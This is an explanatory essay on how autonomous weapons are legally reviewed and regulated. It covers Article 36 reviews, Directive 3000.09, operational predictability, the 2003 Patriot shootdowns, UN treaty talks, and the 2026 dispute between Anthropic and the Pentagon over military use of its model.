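The legal review of new weapons is based on Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The duty to review begins when a state starts to study a weapon and continues through development, purchase and adoption. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the first check can be light, but the state must examine the weapon more closely once development begins. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review and can't rely on the seller's.

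The protocol doesn't say who should review a weapon. Some states have standing committees, but a single official or even a battlefield commander may conduct the review. The reviewer needs to know all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law, and to understand the test results. Buchan doubts that a battlefield commander could do this for a complicated AI system, even with a legal adviser.

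Reviewers consider the normal or expected use of a weapon and leave out possible misuse. They first ask whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts the weapon, and then whether a general one does. No rule sets a maximum rate of mistaken attacks on civilians, comparable to the limits aircraft engineers work to.

Reviewers can approve a weapon with restrictions. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that accurately distinguishes soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in a storm. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to the first set of conditions, as an operational design domain does for a car.

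Good test results may not be enough to approve a learned component. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a weapon's success in telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". The lack of an explanation can't be decisive by itself, since the FDA approved clozapine without knowing how it worked. But a drug's future patients will probably resemble those in its trial, while an enemy has every reason to make the battlefield unlike the test range. Enemies can also tamper with the software, or alter a school bus's appearance so that the weapon classifies it as a military transport.

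Buchan therefore puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the weapon to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the state must not use the weapon.

Programs that only suggest targets raise the question of what counts as a weapon. Israel has used one called Lavender to pick out suspected members of armed groups and another called Gospel to pick out buildings, with people making the final decisions. Buchan classes both as "means of warfare", which Article 36 covers. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a similar American program might not be reviewed.

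The arrangement depends on states reviewing their new weapons, and few appear to do so. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The reviews are usually secret, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a rigorous one from a formality.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. For autonomous weapons it adds a second procedure, which the Pentagon set out in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023.

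The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, since a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may already have exercised enough judgement.

Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or get further instructions from the operator. The design must also reduce the probability and consequences of failures, including attacks on the wrong target. Like Article 36, the directive sets no acceptable rate for such attacks.

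Senior officials approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the armed forces receive the weapon, the same group must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

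Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or overwhelming attack. This exemption makes sense because incoming missiles leave little time to deliberate and are easier to recognise than people. But the 2003 Iraq war showed that defensive weapons can endanger friendly aircraft.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally alter its design or performance. After smaller changes, engineers repeat earlier tests to check that the safety features still work.

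### Knowing the average and knowing the next strike

A military system can perform as well in use as it did in tests and still take individual actions that people did not anticipate. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes two meanings of predictability in military systems. *Technical predictability* is the extent to which a system performs as well in use as it did in tests, in earlier use or on its training data. *Operational predictability* is the extent to which people can anticipate its individual actions. The first is close to aggregate predictability and the second to behavioural predictability.

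A drone that explores tunnels can be reliable overall without being predictable in each action. It may map 98 tunnels in 100 without getting stuck, as it did in trials, but the soldiers who send it in can't say which way it will turn, because they are using it to find out what is down there. An armed drone that searches a valley for radar stations has the same problem, with worse consequences. Its crew may know how often it hits a radar but not which one it will attack.

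In the opposite case, suppose a guided bomb only flies to coordinates its crew typed in. The crew can foresee what the bomb will try to do, but if the enemy jams its satellite signal, it may land 200 metres from those coordinates, even though it landed within five metres in tests.

A review needs to cover both how often the weapon errs, which reviewers learn from test results, and where it might act, which the commander has to foresee to keep civilians out of its way. Operational predictability is never complete for a machine that reacts to its surroundings, even when it works perfectly. Commanders can partly compensate by limiting where and how long it operates. For example, an unforeseen choice among three warships in an otherwise empty sea puts few civilians in danger.

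### Patriot

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer identifies aircraft and missiles using rules that engineers wrote. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. Ten days later Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

The British inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the definition. That definition covered missiles found all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was apparently not working. The battery also lacked a communications link that might have given its crew a fuller picture of the sky.

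The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they believed the missile was heading for them. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, reclassification helped to delay the braking.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. The roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If we assume two million observations, two shootdowns of friendly aircraft would be one fatal error per million. Such a low error rate would look excellent in a report, and few tests would reveal the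 error.

The board also found that the system operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but its crews did not face one in Iraq. The Patriot had done roughly what its rules specified, as the A320's software did in Warsaw. A weapon that uses written rules instead of a neural network can therefore still surprise its users. But investigators could read the Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile afterwards and see that it was too broad.

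### Should unpredictable weapons be banned?

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also ban those designed or used to target people, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it strikes. Other autonomous weapons could be used only away from civilians and under effective human supervision, with limits on their targets, area and duration.

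It argues for acting early by citing precedent. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. They tried restricting landmines first and agreed on a full ban only after the mines had done great harm to civilians.

Opponents reply that existing law and careful testing are enough. The law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons whatever technology they use, as the ICRC itself says, and a reviewer can reject a weapon that fails its tests. A new ban might also block a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the one it replaced. Artillery crews can't say where each shell will land either, but the law lets them fire based on how widely they know their shells scatter.

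The comparison with artillery is partly valid, but the errors differ. A shell that misses usually lands fairly near its target, so the crew can keep a margin between the target and the nearest houses. A weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may strike anywhere in its search area. A commander can create a similar margin by keeping that area small, which is one of the limits the ICRC proposes. Relying on reviews is harder to defend while so few countries are known to conduct them.

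A ban also needs a dividing line. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that predictability is a spectrum and that no real weapon is likely to sit at either end of it. They would treat it as one risk factor among several. Their method, which they adapt from research on climate change, considers four things:

- the hazard, such as the size of the explosive or the weapon's ability to adapt
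- the people and property exposed to it
- how vulnerable they are
- the measures that could limit the harm, such as a remote off switch

On this view, a very unpredictable system that could do almost no damage might be acceptable. An unpredictable drone that fires nets at other drones over open water is less worrying than a fairly predictable one that drops cluster bombs near a town. Blanchard and colleagues compare their approach to the British ALARP rule.

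It is hard to decide whose tolerance of risk counts. HSE can set a limit on the risk to a family beside a chemical plant because Parliament answers to both the family and the plant's owner. Civilians near a battlefield may live in the enemy's country and have no say in what the attacker's government considers tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues want a broad international forum to settle the thresholds, but they concede that defining a global community for this purpose is hard. Until such a forum exists, attackers themselves would in practice assess the risk they impose on others.

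The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that a machine's reliability depends on its user and the context, so it is not a fixed property of the machine. The Patriot missile system fits this account well. Its radar and software suited a crew under heavy missile attack, but they were dangerous in a sky full of friendly aircraft when used by a crew trained to trust them. In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Wood also argues that explanations of how a system works help its designers more than the soldiers who use it, and that good cooperation between soldier and machine matters more than such explanations.

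If Wood is right, regulators can't certify a weapon as reliable in general, only for a crew with specified training under specified conditions. The machine still has to be predictable, because an instructor can't teach soldiers when to distrust a weapon if nobody knows when it fails. Human supervision also has the weaknesses found in studies of drivers, and the Patriot's crew had only a minute to act.

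### Weapons that change after review

The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if it keeps learning after activation, because it may then apply force in ways its users did not foresee. It has similar doubts about swarms, in which many machines react to each other and a commander can at best assign probabilities to their combined behavior.

Governments have found some common ground on this. A UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) says that states should ensure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would still allow engineers to retrain a model between missions, as long as it stays frozen during them.

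It is harder to decide when retraining calls for a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Turning a program that guards a state's own computers into one that attacks the enemy's would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Australia wants autonomous weapons reviewed throughout their lives, including in service.

Buchan's test works well when engineers can see what they have changed. Suppose an army retrains its tank detector every week because the enemy keeps inventing new camouflage. The engineers mean to change only how it recognises tanks, but they can't tell from its weights whether it has also begun to mistake buses for tanks. They have to test it to learn whether the change was material, so even Buchan's view seems to require some form of continuous checking.

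The FDA's advance approval of planned changes to medical devices is a possible model. A reviewer could approve the weekly retraining beforehand, provided each version passes a fixed standard on new images of buses, ambulances and tractors. This would be very hard to maintain in wartime, because soldiers may die during a month of testing if the old detector now misses the enemy's tanks, and an army can't count on its opponent to wait for tests too.

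### The UN talks

The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Their December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The July 2026 draft went further and, according to the ICRC, called for the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Neither phrase comes with a way to measure whether a weapon meets it. The ICRC welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiation but objected that it contained no ban on targeting people and had dropped an earlier provision limiting targets to objects that are military by nature.

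The group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The treaty's members then had to decide at a conference in Geneva in November whether to start negotiating binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, adds that Russia rejected the word "negotiate".

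Governments instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Any single government can still block the result in 2028, so for now the drafts are useful mainly as a record of what most states would accept.

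### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the American government and Anthropic argued over who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon. The company's language model, Claude, was already running on classified military networks. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose.

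Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. Language-model agents often get different results when they repeat a task, which supports his doubt about reliability, though researchers tested them on office work, not weapons.

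The Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement. It objected to letting a private company decide how the armed forces may use a product they have bought. When the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the company's military business. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to access the classified systems to do so.

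In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

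Anthropic feared that the model would behave unpredictably, while the Pentagon was worried about unpredictable changes to it by the supplier. The Pentagon could largely remove its worry by keeping a frozen copy of the model and testing every update before installing it. The frozen copy would still make the mistakes it made when it was frozen, and the Pentagon would need the realistic tests in Directive 3000.09 to find out how often.
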